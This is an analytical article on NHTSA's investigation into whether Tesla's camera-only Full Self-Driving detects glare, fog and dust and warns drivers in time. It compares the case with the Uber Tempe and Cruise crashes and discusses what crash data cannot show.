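Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. It perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

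The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD (PE24031) on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3 cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked about FSD's ability to detect and respond to hazards in poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect had narrowed to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

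NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

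One sentence in the document bears directly on tracking. It says that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". As worded, this refers to additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, not to the nine. It could hardly describe all nine, since the fatal one involved a pedestrian. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were.

The sentence also combines two failures, losing track of a car and never detecting it. A longer memory might have helped with the first but not the second. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes involved each. Neither failure involves a stale track, and the published documents describe no case in which FSD kept tracking a vehicle that was no longer there.

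Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. An earlier warning would count as an effect even if the driver still crashed, so the update may have prevented fewer than three. In its opening document for the engineering analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about the monitor both as first deployed and as updated.

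The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and includes newer model years. NHTSA will also examine six recent incidents that it calls potentially related. It identifies these only by report number, so it is too early to put the total at fifteen crashes.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, it asks for the measurements an outside engineer would need to judge the monitor.

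In response to the requests on timing, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. The first two delays add up to the monitor's time to alert. For each crash, Tesla must also give the number and type of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the crash. It must list any conditions that the system cannot recognise.

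A monitor that detects glare correctly can still fail in practice if the driver doesn't notice the alert. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

In another request, the agency asks about two components called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", without explaining either name. It asks how large their training, validation and test sets are and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, which suggests that both are learned classifiers. It also requests their decision thresholds and their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Those counts would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but only for the test data Tesla chose. The agency also asks which of the crashed cars had the Ranker installed.

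A related request covers what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Uber introduced its one-second delay because of the same concern about false alarms.

The request that drew the most press attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and it wants the related emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records. The document is not public, and its title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

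Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. No reply appears to be public, and there is no sign that the case has closed. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in October 2026, describes the investigation in the present tense. Tesla may have replied confidentially. It asked NHTSA to keep its entire response confidential in a separate case about its Cybercab robotaxi, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

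### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for removing radar. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

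The noise argument has some support, since late camera images did harm in Fan and colleagues' tests, which shows that an extra sensor can make things worse. But radar's value depends heavily on conditions. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a radar with one of 1 metre. The best weighted average of the two has a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, hardly better than the camera alone. If glare raises the camera's standard deviation to 5 metres, the best average still has one of just under 1 metre. A test run mostly in clear weather would therefore show almost no benefit from radar, even if radar helped a great deal in glare.

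That benefit depends on the software detecting when the camera has got worse. If it keeps the clear-weather weights of 80% camera and 20% radar, the standard deviation in glare is 4 metres, and the radar barely helps. Adding radar would therefore still require a working degradation monitor, unless the software could use disagreement between the sensors as the warning.

Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but they also crash in fog and glare. A dazzled driver normally knows it and can slow down or lower the sun visor. NHTSA alleges that FSD often fails to detect in time that its cameras' view is impaired.

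According to NHTSA, Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which vehicles. The reported claim is about glare, and the method seems less likely to reveal a car hidden by thick fog or dust, because little light from the car reaches the camera.

Jalopnik argues that radar would have detected obstacles in these conditions, since glare, fog and dust have little effect on it. This is plausible, and the Tempe crash provides a little evidence for it. Uber's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. The evidence is limited because the crash happened at night rather than in glare, and a detector may pick up more or less from the camera data than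 a person can see in the recording.

According to Electrek, Tesla removed radar against the advice of its engineers, who had warned that cameras alone would be vulnerable to environmental interference. NHTSA's published documents don't confirm this or show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Testing that claim would require running the same software task with and without radar in the same poor visibility. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for any such comparisons, including tests from before and after the 2021 change.

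### The cases side by side

| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco | Tesla, several crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed | Pedestrian, by radar 5.6 s and lidar 5.2 s before impact | Both sections of the bus, then only the rear one | Images degraded by glare, fog or dust |
| Kept | Her current position and latest class | Expected motion of the hidden front section | Not disclosed |
| Dropped | Her earlier positions, at each change of class | No object; the rear section's slowing had too little effect | In the additional crashes, a lead vehicle, if FSD had detected it |
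| Warned of | Collision, 0.2 s before impact | Not reported; no driver on board | Poor visibility, just before the crash or not at all |

The missing entry in Tesla's column matters most for the question of stale tracks. Investigators could reconstruct Uber's tracking decisions to a tenth of a second because the company gave the NTSB its recorded data and a playback of the sensor output. Nothing comparable is public for FSD, so outsiders can't tell whether its memory failed or its detector found nothing.

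### What crash evidence leaves out

Nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate without knowing how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes would be about one per million miles if it had driven 10 million miles in such conditions, or about one per 110 million if it had driven a billion. The monthly mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not provide this figure. The rate would also be uncertain because of chance. If the crashes were independent, a count of nine would be compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17.

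The count is probably incomplete as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla may also receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communication system, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. If so, the count would omit some of the most severe crashes.

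Other crashes are debated publicly before anyone has confirmed what the software was doing. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed his account or established that poor visibility played any part. Vehicle logs might resolve both questions, but until then the crash is not evidence about degraded cameras.

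Manufacturers also produced nearly all the estimates of what different software would have done. Uber replayed its own crash, Cruise simulated its own collision, and Tesla assessed its own update. These companies have the data and code needed to run the tests, but they also have an interest in the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to the software.

Crash records are also a biased sample of tracking errors. A vehicle that loses track of a real object may hit it, which leads to a report. A vehicle that keeps a track for an object that has gone is more likely to brake needlessly and drive on, so this error enters the records mainly when someone behind fails to stop in time. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. Some of those may have followed needless braking,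 but the NTSB doesn't give their causes.
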